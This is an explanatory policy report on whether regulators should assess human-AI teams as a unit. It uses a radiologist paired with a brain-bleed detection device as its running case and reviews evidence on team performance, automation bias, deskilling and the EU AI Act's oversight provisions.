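# Should regulation cover human-AI teams, and how would it fit with central AI law?

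## What a human-AI team is and what regulating one would mean

A human-AI team consists of one or more people and one or more AI systems that work toward a shared goal and depend on each other's work. Most safety rules do not address such teams directly. Some set conditions on the AI system and others on the person who uses it, and different bodies often enforce the two kinds.

A typical case is a radiologist who checks head CT scans for bleeding in the brain, using an AI device that the hospital has bought. The device highlights suspect regions on each scan and gives a score for the probability of bleeding. The radiologist looks at the scan and the score, then makes the diagnosis. A professional regulator has licensed the radiologist and can act against poor practice, and a product regulator has approved the device and can act if it proves unsafe. It is less clear who, if anyone, has to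 check how accurately the radiologist reads scans with the device.

In the United Kingdom, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices, and ten other organisations regulate health professionals. The Professional Standards Authority, which oversees those ten, argued in its *Response to the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) that professional regulation needs to align with device regulation. It also wanted incident reports to separate, where possible, faults in the product from problems in how people use it, such as poor training or a misunderstood output. Many incidents will fit one of these categories, but some may not. Suppose the device gives a faint bleed a low score, an error within the rate its approval allows. Reassured by the score, the radiologist spends less time on the scan than they would have without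 it. The device has worked to specification and the radiologist has followed the hospital's normal practice, but the patient goes home with a bleed that the radiologist might have found without the device.

*What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) gives this same pairing of a qualified clinician and an AI medical device as an example of a team that goes beyond its individually regulated components.

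### Teams and tools

Researchers disagree about how much a pairing needs to count as a team. *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way* (Berretta, Tausch and colleagues, 2023) reviews the field and proposes a demanding definition. Besides interdependence and a common goal, it includes complementary abilities, roles that change as the work goes on, two-way communication, a shared understanding of the situation, and trust. The paper treats teaming as the closest form of contact between people and technology, with a social bond as well as a division of labour. The radiologist and the device would probably not meet this definition, because the device has a fixed role and no understanding of what the radiologist intends.

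*Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) uses the term much more loosely. It counts any decision a person makes with an AI system's help as a human-AI team's decision, and excludes only full automation. Doctors making diagnoses are among the standard cases. One reason it gives for treating the person and the system as a unit is that, after exchanging information, they can settle on an answer that neither proposed at the start.

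The looser reading is more useful for regulation. The joint result affects the patient whether or not the radiologist thinks of the device as a colleague, and an inspector can establish who depends on whom far more easily than whether trust exists. But the looser reading is also broader, so some may object that the term is too vague for law.

A broad definition also makes it harder to say where ordinary tool use stops. Hughes and Habli point out that, with some generosity, one could find interdependence in a vehicle, an automatic light or a calculator. Researchers who want to draw a line often look at whether each side's work depends on the other's, and whether someone deliberately set up the arrangement to last beyond a single use. A regulator also has reason to look at whether the output changes the person's judgement. An accountant carries on as before once a calculator supplies a number,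 but a haemorrhage score may arrive while the radiologist is still forming a view, and it could affect where they look and for how long.

### Five types of team in the research

Experiments on human-AI teams cover very different arrangements. Hughes and Habli searched three databases for work published before April 2025 that used the phrase. From 552 records they kept 53 papers, which report 54 studies. They sorted the studies with a scheme that psychologists had built for all-human teams, using four features:

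- task interdependence: members act one after the other (sequential), go back and forth in a pair (reciprocal), or all work jointly (intensive)
- role structure: members have distinct roles that they cannot swap (functional), or each could do any part of the work (divisional)
- leadership: one member leads throughout (designated), or several lead at the same time (distributed)
- communication: messages pass up and down a hierarchy (chain), or freely among all members (star).

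The scheme's other two features, the members' physical location and the team's life span, were hard to apply to software, so the sorting leaves them out. The sorting produced five clusters with at least three studies each, which together contain 42 of the studies, from 41 of the papers.

| Cluster | Members | Interdependence | Roles | Leadership | Communication | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
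| AI Assistant | 2 | Sequential | Functional | Designated | Chain | 18 |
| Ad hoc Dependency | 3 or more | Intensive | Functional | Distributed | Star | 11 |
| Ad hoc Forced Dependency | 2 | Reciprocal | Functional | Designated | Chain | 6 |
| Paired Equanimity | 2 | Reciprocal | Divisional | Distributed | Star | 4 |
| Group Equanimity | 3 or more | Intensive | Divisional | Distributed | Star | 3 |

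In an AI Assistant team, the AI typically supplies a prediction or recommendation and the person makes the final decision, for example when labelling photographs of dog breeds. In an Ad hoc Dependency team, at least three members with different jobs work closely together, such as an AI navigator, a human pilot and a human photographer on a simulated reconnaissance flight. An Ad hoc Forced Dependency team pairs one person with one AI, and neither can reach the goal alone. In one study, each had access to only some of the steps in a cooking game. In Paired Equanimity, a person and an AI do the same job and share the lead, like two cars passing the ball in the video game *Rocket League*. Group Equanimity is the same arrangement with three or more members, as when several people and an AI agree on answers to a quiz.

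In these five clusters, teams with a single leader always communicate in a chain, and those with shared leadership in a star. The clusters therefore differ in how work passes between members, whether members could swap jobs, and who is in charge. These differences limit how well findings from one kind of team apply to another. For example, an experiment on shared leadership in *Rocket League* has little bearing on a radiologist who always makes the final decision.

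The radiologist and the device fit the AI Assistant cluster, which is the largest of the five and the hardest to justify calling a team. Hughes and Habli find it difficult to explain how the AI in these studies is more than a tool, since the person could complete the whole task alone and is the only one who can make the final decision. They calculate that 25 of the 54 studies would not qualify if a team had to include an AI that has unique abilities and that people perceive as a teammate. But not all clinical work falls into this cluster. One healthcare simulation in the review, in which four people worked with an AI that suggested diagnoses and ran the patient's ventilator, belongs with the Ad hoc Dependency teams. A single rule for clinical human-AI teams would have to suit both kinds of team.

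The clusters describe what researchers have chosen to study, not what workplaces do. Games were the most common application, and 34 of the papers paired one person with one AI. The search also missed work that uses related terms such as "human-autonomy teaming", and only one person coded the papers.

### Taking part in a decision and overseeing it

Human oversight means that a person monitors an AI system and can question, override or stop it. A rule on oversight does not necessarily cover a human-AI team, because a person in the team may be doing the work while someone else watches, or nobody does.

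*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) separates a task layer from an oversight layer. In its example of scan reading, the task layer contains the haemorrhage-detection device, the radiologists or emergency clinicians who review its flags, and the hospital's clinical protocols. In the oversight layer, a senior radiologist audits diagnoses and a clinical safety officer watches for drift, a gradual change in how well the device performs. Oversight in this sense requires an organisation to assign people to it and train them.

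Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish the roles by whether the process would still produce a decision without the person's contribution. If it would not, the person takes part in the decision, and the role is constitutive. If the process runs by default and the person can only stop or change it, the role is corrective. Oversight is a corrective role. When a hospital system releases a report only after a radiologist signs it, the radiologist's role is constitutive. When software sorts the queue by urgency and a radiologist can move a patient up but need not do anything, the role is corrective. A modest design change can turn one role into the other. For example, a constitutive role becomes corrective if a system that used to wait for a person's approval now proceeds unless the person vetoes the decision within thirty seconds.

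A person can take part in a process without overseeing it. For example, a radiologist who signs every report without reading it is a necessary step in the process but does not supervise it.

The same person often both uses the AI and oversees it. Gaube and colleagues count a radiologist who corrects errors in an AI-generated report as real-time oversight. Baum and Laux consider this risky because the radiologist has to judge a process that they are also running. One risk is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own judgement or other evidence should have ruled it out. Where nobody else can watch in real time, Baum and Laux suggest that someone independent review patterns across many cases. They also suggest designing the system to show when the user's judgement departs from an independent benchmark.

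The more an oversight rule demands, the more it regulates how the team works. Gaube and colleagues describe three levels of effective oversight. At the lowest level, a person takes over when the AI fails. At the middle level, the person catches its errors. At the highest level, the person overrides the AI when it is wrong and relies on it when it is right, up to the point where the pair outperforms either one alone. A rule that demanded the highest level would come close to regulating the team itself. A hospital could meet the lowest level with a clinician who steps in when the device breaks down, and still know nothing about how the two perform together on an ordinary day.

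Human-AI teams also differ in how much the person's thinking depends on the system. In breast screening, as Baum and Laux describe it, the radiologist could in principle reach the same judgement without the AI's flags. But a surgeon who operates through an augmented-reality overlay, which shows structures beneath the tissue, cannot form the same judgements during the operation without it. A regulator can therefore learn something useful about the radiologist by testing the person alone, but much less about the surgeon.

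### Rules for the parts and rules for the team

A component rule sets a condition on one part of the team, such as requiring the radiologist to be licensed or the device to be approved. Requiring radiologists to take a course in AI, or manufacturers to make the score easier to read, is also a component rule. A team requirement sets a condition on the people and the AI working together. For example, a rule might let a hospital use the device only if the hospital shows that its radiologists miss no more bleeds with the device than without it.

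Someone has to be responsible for meeting a team requirement. The EU's AI Act distinguishes the provider, which develops an AI system and puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it in its work. Here the manufacturer is the provider and the hospital is the deployer. A team requirement would probably need something from both, because the manufacturer knows how the device behaves but not how a particular hospital staffs its night shift, and the hospital may have little insight into the device.

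The hospital could also check the team without a regulator requiring it. Assurance means producing and checking evidence that a system is acceptably safe or meets a stated requirement. *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021), from CDEI, a body that advised the UK government on data and AI, describes three parties to assurance: those responsible for the system, those who examine it, and those who rely on the result. In its account, regulation and standards set criteria, and assurance provides information about whether organisations follow them. Under external regulation, a body outside the organisation that builds or uses the team sets and enforces the rules. A hospital that relies only on its own assurance chooses the criteria and decides what to do about a poor result.

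Organisations often present such evidence in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. What a safety case covers depends on what its writers count as the system. *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments* (Preston, Sujan and Habli, 2025) describes one method for building a safety case for a machine-learning component and another for an autonomous system in its environment. It also reviews 22 projects from a single research programme, in fields from healthcare to mining. Although the programme existed to study the assurance of autonomous technology, only one project, on an AI tool for the Welsh Ambulance Service, had applied a method for understanding the wider work setting. Because all 22 projects came from one programme, the count is weak evidence about industry at large.

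Central regulation means one AI law, one AI regulator or both, covering many sectors, as the EU's AI Act does. Sector regulation covers AI along with everything else in one field, such as medicine, nuclear power or aviation. European aviation rules already include human-AI teaming as one of their levels of AI. Choosing sector regulation alone would not settle who checks the radiologist and the device together, because medicine already has separate regulators for each and neither covers the pair.

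In the UK, the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026) advised the government on a future framework, and its remit covered clinical practice and organisational governance as well as devices. According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, a trade press report, the Commission found that AI products depend on "the data, workflows, people and organisations around them". It recommended distinct responsibilities for manufacturers, healthcare providers, professionals and regulators, with contracts that state which risk controls the manufacturer and the healthcare provider will each supply. The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October, in the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026).

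Separate duties for each party do not set a condition on their joint performance, so every party could meet its duties while radiologists still read scans worse with the device than without it. The Commission's proposal for staged authorisation comes closer to a team requirement. It would let a device go first to healthcare providers that can demonstrate their readiness, and evidence from that use would support full authorisation.

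An official has to decide whether to regulate the team as such or to rely on component rules, oversight duties and each organisation's own assurance. The official also has to decide whether responsibility should go to a central AI regulator, the existing sector regulators or some combination. The two decisions are separate, so an official could favour a team requirement and leave it to medical regulators, or favour a central AI regulator and have it examine only products. Evidence that teams perform differently from their parts would strengthen the case for a team requirement, but it would not show which body should enforce one.

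## Finding out whether a team performs differently from its parts

Team requirements assume that approving the device and licensing the radiologist do not give a regulator enough information to predict how accurately the two will read scans together. If they did, a separate check on the pair would add little. Simple arithmetic shows which other facts the regulator needs, and experiments on clinicians and the public show how much those facts vary.

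### An invented example

Suppose the haemorrhage device alone catches 90% of the scans that contain a bleed. The radiologist may wrongly reject some of its correct findings, and may also find some of the bleeds that it missed. The arithmetic needs three quantities, and all the values given for them here are invented:

- S is the share of bleeds that the device catches
- w is the share of its correct findings that the radiologist wrongly rejects
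- r is the share of its misses that the radiologist rescues.

The team then catches this share of the bleeds:

S(1 − w) + (1 − S)r

The left-hand term is the share of bleeds that the device caught and the radiologist accepted. The right-hand term is the share that the radiologist found after the device missed them. With S = 0.90, w = 0.10 and r = 0.20, the terms are 81% and 2%, so the team catches 83% of bleeds, fewer than the 90% that the device catches alone. With the same device but w = 0.02 and r = 0.60, the team catches 94.2%.

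The team beats the device only if rescued misses outnumber wrongly rejected findings, so (1 − S)r must be greater than Sw. When S is 0.90, the device makes nine correct findings for every miss, so r must be greater than 9w. A radiologist who rejects 5% of the correct findings must therefore rescue more than 45% of the misses for the team to beat the device.

Neither existing approval provides w or r. The manufacturer's tests can estimate S. Training and examinations give some idea of how many bleeds a radiologist finds unaided, but not how many they find after seeing the device's score. A radiologist who ignored the device would perform as they do without it, and one who always agreed with it would perform as the device does. Most radiologists probably fall between these extremes, and a regulator can't tell where without watching them use the device.

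The formula leaves out false alarms. Suppose the device wrongly flags 10% of healthy scans. The radiologist dismisses 70% of these false alarms, but wrongly flags 1% of the healthy scans the device passed. Among 100 scans with a bleed and 1,000 without, the weaker team would miss 17 bleeds and raise 39 false alarms, while the device alone would miss 10 bleeds and raise 100 false alarms. Some hospitals might reasonably prefer that team, depending on how harmful a missed bleed is compared with an unnecessary follow-up.

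### Experiments that test the team and each part

To measure the gap between a team and its parts, researchers have to test the person alone, the AI alone and the two together on the same task. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 such experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It converted each result to Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores, so that results on different scales could be combined. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. On average, the teams did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the person or the AI was better alone (g = −0.23).

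The average conceals opposite results. Where people were better than the AI, the team beat both (g = 0.46). Where the AI was better, the team did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). One set of experiments in the review shows the contrast clearly, because it used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
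| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI, but did not test this.

These results only partly support the premise. A regulator who knew that people were better than the AI at identifying birds could have guessed that the team would do well, but not that it would score 90%. Averaging the people's score and the AI's would have given 77%. The results also varied far more between experiments than chance would explain, and much of that variation remained after the researchers accounted for relative ability and the type of task.

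Most of the experiments in the 2024 review used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the review for generative AI, using 1,955 results from 420 papers, with almost no overlap with the earlier set. Teams again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). Only 171 of the results, fewer than 9%, came from experiments that had also tested the AI alone. The rest can show whether AI helped people, but not whether people added anything to the AI.

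Both estimates have weaknesses. For the 2026 review, AI agents searched for papers, screened them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked a sample of only 30 papers at each stage. The comparison with the better part is slightly biased against teams, because when the person and the AI are about equally good, the higher score is partly due to chance and tends to overstate real ability. This comparison also includes only experiments in which the person and the AI could each do the task alone, which excludes cases such as the surgeon who depends on an augmented-reality overlay.

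How the work is divided may matter too. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 review, the AI gave its input and a person then made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance, and their average result was positive but too uncertain to rely on. With more evidence by 2026, Vaccaro and colleagues found that teams with some division of labour did better than teams without it, relative to both people alone and the better of the two parts. This was an exploratory comparison across different experiments, so other features of those experiments may explain the difference.

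### When the person decides what the AI sees

Unlike the haemorrhage device, which receives the whole scan directly, a chatbot receives only what its user types. The user therefore affects how accurate the AI is as well as how its advice is used, so S in the formula is not a fixed property of a chatbot.

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested this with 1,298 adults in the UK. Each participant read one or two of ten medical scenarios, named the conditions that might explain the symptoms, and chose one of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants either to one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, whose members could use any source they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight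 to a website they trusted.

When the researchers gave the models the full text of the scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Participants who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group had 1.76 times higher odds of naming a relevant condition than the chatbot users. The models alone chose the right course of action in 56.3% of cases. Participants with chatbots did so in fewer than 44.2%, which was no better than the control group's result.

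The transcripts show that information was lost at two points. Depending on the model, the chatbot mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, well below its score when given the full text. Participants then often left the correct suggestion out of their final answer. Bean and colleagues closely read a sample of 30 conversations and found that in 16, the participant's opening message gave only part of the necessary information. Small differences in wording could also change the chatbot's advice. Two participants described a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar terms, but the chatbot told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

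The researchers also checked whether cheaper tests would have predicted these failures. They gave the models medical licensing exam questions about the same medical conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80% where its human users scored below 20%. They then replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, and they did poorly on different scenarios than real people did. This is strong evidence for the premise, because neither the exam questions nor the simulated patients gave a good estimate of how well people did with the models.

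One objection is that the test of the models alone was too easy. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that a ready-written case skips the work of finding out which facts matter, which doctors do by taking a patient's history. On this view, 94.9% overstates what the chatbots could have done for a patient, so some of the gap comes from the test and not from poor teamwork. That seems right, but a regulator relying on such a test would still have expected far better results than the public got.

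All three models date from 2024. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks, but leave open whether users would benefit. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested how well later models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, judged how urgently patients needed care. The measured failure rate depended partly on whether the prompt looked like an exam question or a patient's message. No people took part, so the results concern the AI alone, but they suggest that changing the format of even a product test can change its results.

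Medical training does not necessarily close the gap. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI in diagnosis, describes a trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. All could use conventional reference sources, and a randomly chosen group could also use GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial was large enough to rule out a big benefit to the physicians but not a modest one. The researchers suggested that the physicians may have written poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but the trial did not test either explanation.

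### Accepting bad advice and rejecting good advice

Researchers need to compare the same person's answers to the same cases with and without AI to find out how often AI corrects people and how often it misleads them. A team's overall score does not show how the team reached it.

In a randomised crossover study, 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals each looked for a torn ligament in 200 knee MRI scans, once with AI and once without. The order was random, and the two rounds were 14 days apart. The clinicians' accuracy was 87.2% without AI and 96.4% with it. Across the 8,000 readings, AI changed 833 diagnoses from wrong to right and 132 from right to wrong. Those 132 made up 45.5% of the clinicians' errors with AI.

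The study's counts also give rough values for the formula, if S now stands for the share of all scans that the AI diagnosed correctly. The AI was right on about 91% of the scans. The clinicians rejected fewer than 1% of its correct diagnoses, and they gave the right answer in about 67% of the readings where it was wrong. Because they rejected so few correct diagnoses, the team needed to correct only about 7% of the AI's errors to beat it. But the AI also made the clinicians worse at catching its errors, since they were right about 77% of the time when they read those same scans without it.

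This happened even though the researchers had told the clinicians before the test not to rely on the AI when its confidence was low, and the screen displayed the confidence level for every scan. When its confidence was lowest, the AI still misled clinicians more often than it corrected them. None of the clinicians interviewed afterwards thought that the AI had misled them, so asking users whether they over-rely on a system is unlikely to be a good check.

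The clinicians who benefited most from the AI were also misled most often. Sports medicine experts improved from 96.5% to 98.2%, and the AI misled each of them on an average of 1.6 scans out of 200. Clinicians from outside the specialty improved from 79.0% to 95.5%, and the AI misled each of them on an average of 4.5 scans. A rule designed only to minimise automation bias might therefore keep the AI from the clinicians it helps most.

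The researchers estimated what would have happened if the system had hidden its advice on the 16 scans where it was most likely to mislead. The misleading cases would have fallen by 41.7% and the corrections by only 3.2%. The researchers did not test this version with real clinicians. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* (2026), a simulation study of the same idea, found that hiding poor advice helped when the person was better than the AI, but that showing all the advice was preferable when the AI was better.

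The knee study took place in a laboratory, with one narrow question and no consequences for patients. Two of its authors worked for a medical AI company. The study is good evidence that AI changes clinicians' judgement in both directions, but weaker evidence of how often this happens in a busy clinic.

Other experiments included more AI errors than a real product would make, to see how people respond to them. Sánchez describes one in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. Experience therefore protects people only partly. These figures are not estimates of how often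 radiologists go wrong in routine screening, where AI errors are much rarer.

The faint bleed with a low score involves a different kind of error. The device fails to flag something, so the radiologist gets no prompt to question. An eye-tracking study in Sánchez's review tested this with ten breast-screening readers from the National Health Service (NHS). On cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) was 71% without AI and 39% with it. In the formula, this is a fall in r. The study had only 60 examinations and deliberately included many AI errors, so the size of the fall is uncertain.

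Training and explanations are the usual remedies, and the evidence for them is mixed. In a trial of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, those who received deliberately wrong suggestions still reasoned less accurately than those who did not. Because all of them had taken the course, the trial cannot show whether it helped. In the 2026 review, Vaccaro and colleagues found that people gained more from AI when it explained its output. But *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial of 111 medical students, found that misleading explanations reduced accuracy and correct ones did not significantly improve it. In an earlier experiment, covered in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, explanations also did not significantly help clinicians who were given systematically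 biased AI predictions. Their accuracy was 61.7% without explanations and 63.9% with them. Explanations may therefore help on average but fail when the AI is wrong.

People over-rely on human advice too. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice harmed physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether they believed it came from an AI or a human expert. People can also trust AI too little. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a study in which AI predictions failed to improve radiologists' average performance because they gave the predictions too little weight. In the formula, their w was too high. Advising these radiologists to be more sceptical of AI would probably have worsened their performance.

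### Breast screening

The best evidence that a team can work well in practice comes from Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard double reading or to screening with AI. In the AI group, the software scored each examination and sent most to one radiologist and the highest-risk ones to two. It also marked suspicious areas.

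*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group. This difference was too small to show that AI reduced interval cancers, but screening with AI met the trial's test for being no worse than standard reading. Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers and standard reading found 73.8%. Specificity, the share of healthy women whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. An earlier analysis of the trial, which Sánchez summarises, found that AI reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

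This design can show things that a laboratory study cannot, because the women were ordinary patients whose care depended on the radiologists' decisions, and the researchers followed them long enough to see which cancers the screening had missed. But the trial had no group in which the AI worked alone, so it cannot show whether the radiologists improved on the software. It tested one AI product in one national programme and did not measure deaths from breast cancer. It also changed both the number of readers and the help they received, so its results apply to the whole arrangement, not to the software alone. A hospital that used the same software differently could not assume the same benefit.

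Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, did include the AI alone. According to the systematic review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, one radiologist with AI detected 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists, and the AI alone 0.98 times as many. Both were statistically no worse than two radiologists. The uncertainty ranges for these two results overlap, so the radiologist may have added a worthwhile number of detections or very few.

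Results from routine screening are also encouraging. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that, in a German study of 463,094 women, screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it. In Denmark, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 after AI came into use, while false positives fell. Neither comparison was randomised, so differences between the women, the radiologists or the periods may explain some of the improvement.

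Why breast screening has gone better than diagnosis with chatbots is unclear. Sánchez suggests that a radiologist can check a marked area on an image quickly, whereas checking a proposed diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. The Swedish arrangement also divides the work by having the software decide how many radiologists read each examination. Either could explain the results, but no trial has compared the two explanations directly. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, found mixed results across clinical AI more generally, often without a clear reason.

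### Loss of skill over time

Most experiments last a few hours or days, so they cannot show whether working with AI changes what people can do without it. This matters for the formula because a radiologist who becomes less practised at finding bleeds will probably catch fewer of the bleeds the device misses.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In a randomised trial that Sánchez describes, software that highlights possible growths raised the share of examinations that found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares examinations that experienced doctors at four Polish centres did without such software, before and after the centres introduced it. The doctors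 found an adenoma in 28.4% of these unaided examinations in the three months before and 22.4% in the three months after.

The study covered 1,443 real examinations by 19 doctors, and the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors. But they did not assign patients or periods at random. Patients examined unaided after the software arrived may have differed from those examined before, and three months is too short to show whether a loss of skill lasts. The result is a reason to look for skill loss elsewhere, but it does not establish that AI causes it. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, a prospective Norwegian trial, has since examined whether the software improves or weakens doctors' own detection. It notes that recent studies of everyday practice have questioned whether the software improves detection as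 much as the early trials suggested.

If skill loss is real, a hospital could pass a test of its team on the day it introduced the device and fail the same test a year later with the same device and staff.

### Whether stronger AI narrows the gap

AI systems are improving quickly, so a regulator needs to know whether the gap between the team and the AI is likely to close without intervention. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) fear that better models may instead lead to poorer outcomes. They infer this from the 2024 review, in which teams did worse than the AI alone when the AI was the stronger part.

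This inference is too strong, because a team can fall behind the AI and still do better than it did before. The table uses the invented example again and holds the radiologist's behaviour constant (w = 0.02 and r = 0.60) while the device improves.

| Device alone catches | Team catches | Team compared with device | Rescue rate needed to match the device |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90.4% | +10.4 points | 8% |
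| 90% | 94.2% | +4.2 points | 18% |
| 95% | 96.1% | +1.1 points | 38% |
| 97% | 96.9% | −0.1 points | 65% |
| 99% | 97.6% | −1.4 points | Not achievable |

As the device improves, the team catches more bleeds, but its advantage over the device shrinks and then disappears. When the device catches 99% of bleeds, even a radiologist who caught all the rest would lose more by wrongly rejecting 2% of the device's correct findings. The experiments in the 2024 review fit this pattern. People gained more from AI when it was better than they were, but the team then did worse than the AI alone.

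The radiologist's behaviour would probably change as the device improved. AHRQ, the US agency for healthcare research, warns that people monitor automated systems poorly, especially very reliable ones, and may stop noticing the few remaining errors. A fall in r would cancel some of the benefit of a better device. If the device improved from 90% to 95% and w stayed at 2%, the team would catch fewer bleeds than before only if r fell from 60% to below 22%. The drop from 71% to 39% in the eye-tracking study suggests that a fall that large is possible, but no experiment has followed the same team through successive improvements in its AI.

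A more accurate AI may also add little to a team if it improves on cases that people would have caught anyway. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of a breast-screening AI on past examinations. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, which the radiologists had not found, the share was 44.5% with the newer version and 45.0% with the older one.

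The two reviews by Vaccaro and colleagues do not settle the question. The team's shortfall against the better of the human or the AI alone was 0.23 in the 2024 review and 0.35 in the 2026 review, but the uncertainty ranges overlap and the experiments involved different tasks. The shortfall shows no sign of having closed. It could close in future because people learn which of the AI's answers to question, or because they stop questioning them. Either way, the team would score at least as well as the AI, but in the second case a radiologist, for example, would no longer catch any of the device's mistakes.

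## Checking what existing rules already require

A new rule for human-AI teams would add little if existing rules already required manufacturers or hospitals to find out how well radiologists read scans with the device. An official needs to know what each existing rule requires, who must comply, whether it is legally binding, and whether it covers the radiologist and the device together or only one of them. The EU's AI Act has the most detailed provisions. Data protection law, guidance on medical devices, vehicle safety rules and South Korea's AI law also deal with people working alongside AI, and European aviation has its own rules on human-AI teaming.

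### When the AI Act's duties begin

Most of the AI Act's duties apply only to high-risk systems. Annex III lists uses that make a system high-risk, such as screening job applicants. Annex I lists EU product laws, including the one on medical devices. An AI system is also high-risk if it is a product covered by one of those laws, or a safety component of such a product, and an outside body must assess the product before sale. The haemorrhage device would normally be high-risk for this reason.

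The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act from 27 July 2026. It rewrote Article 4 (AI literacy). It kept the wording of Articles 14 (human oversight) and 26 (deployers) but postponed both because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Provision | Systems | Wording changed in 2026 | Applies from |
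|---|---|---|---|
| Article 4 | All AI systems | Yes | 2 February 2025 (new wording from 27 July 2026) |
| Articles 14 and 26 | High-risk under Annex III, such as recruitment tools | No | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 14 and 26 | High-risk under Annex I, such as the haemorrhage device | No | 2 August 2028 |

Many devices already on the market may never come under Articles 14 and 26. If a high-risk system was on sale before the relevant date, the Act applies to it only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The manufacturer can keep selling new copies of the same model, so a hospital could buy today's haemorrhage device in 2029 and have no duties under Article 26. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. These systems may include some devices in public hospitals.

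The test for losing the exemption covers only the device. The exemption would continue even if a hospital halved the time radiologists spend on each scan or gave the work to less experienced staff. Either change could affect the team's results more than a software update would.

### Article 14: designing for oversight

Article 14 legally binds the provider, which here is the manufacturer. The European Commission's *Article 14*, a consolidated text from July 2026, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. The provider can build safeguards into the system, identify measures for the deployer to take, or do both.

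The provider must supply the system in a way that enables the people overseeing it to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it performs unexpectedly
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard or reverse its output
- stop it safely.

The manufacturer of the haemorrhage device might comply with Article 14 by publishing the device's error rates for faint bleeds, showing a confidence level beside each score, warning radiologists about over-reliance and letting them dismiss a flag. These are all features of the device or its documents. Article 14 sets no limit on how often radiologists accept wrong scores, and it does not require anyone to count how often they do.

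It is unclear how much the word "effectively" adds. On a demanding reading, a manufacturer must test a device with people to know whether they can oversee it effectively, and a device whose errors radiologists usually miss would fail. The stated purpose of minimising risk supports this reading. But the list of abilities applies only "as appropriate and proportionate" and does not mention joint accuracy, so a manufacturer could reasonably argue that a clear warning and a working override are enough. The technical standards that will support the Act could settle the point, but they are among the late documents that led to the postponement.

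The knee MRI experiment shows why awareness may not be enough. It included a warning about low-confidence advice and on-screen confidence levels, which are the kinds of measures Article 14 calls for, but the AI still misled clinicians.

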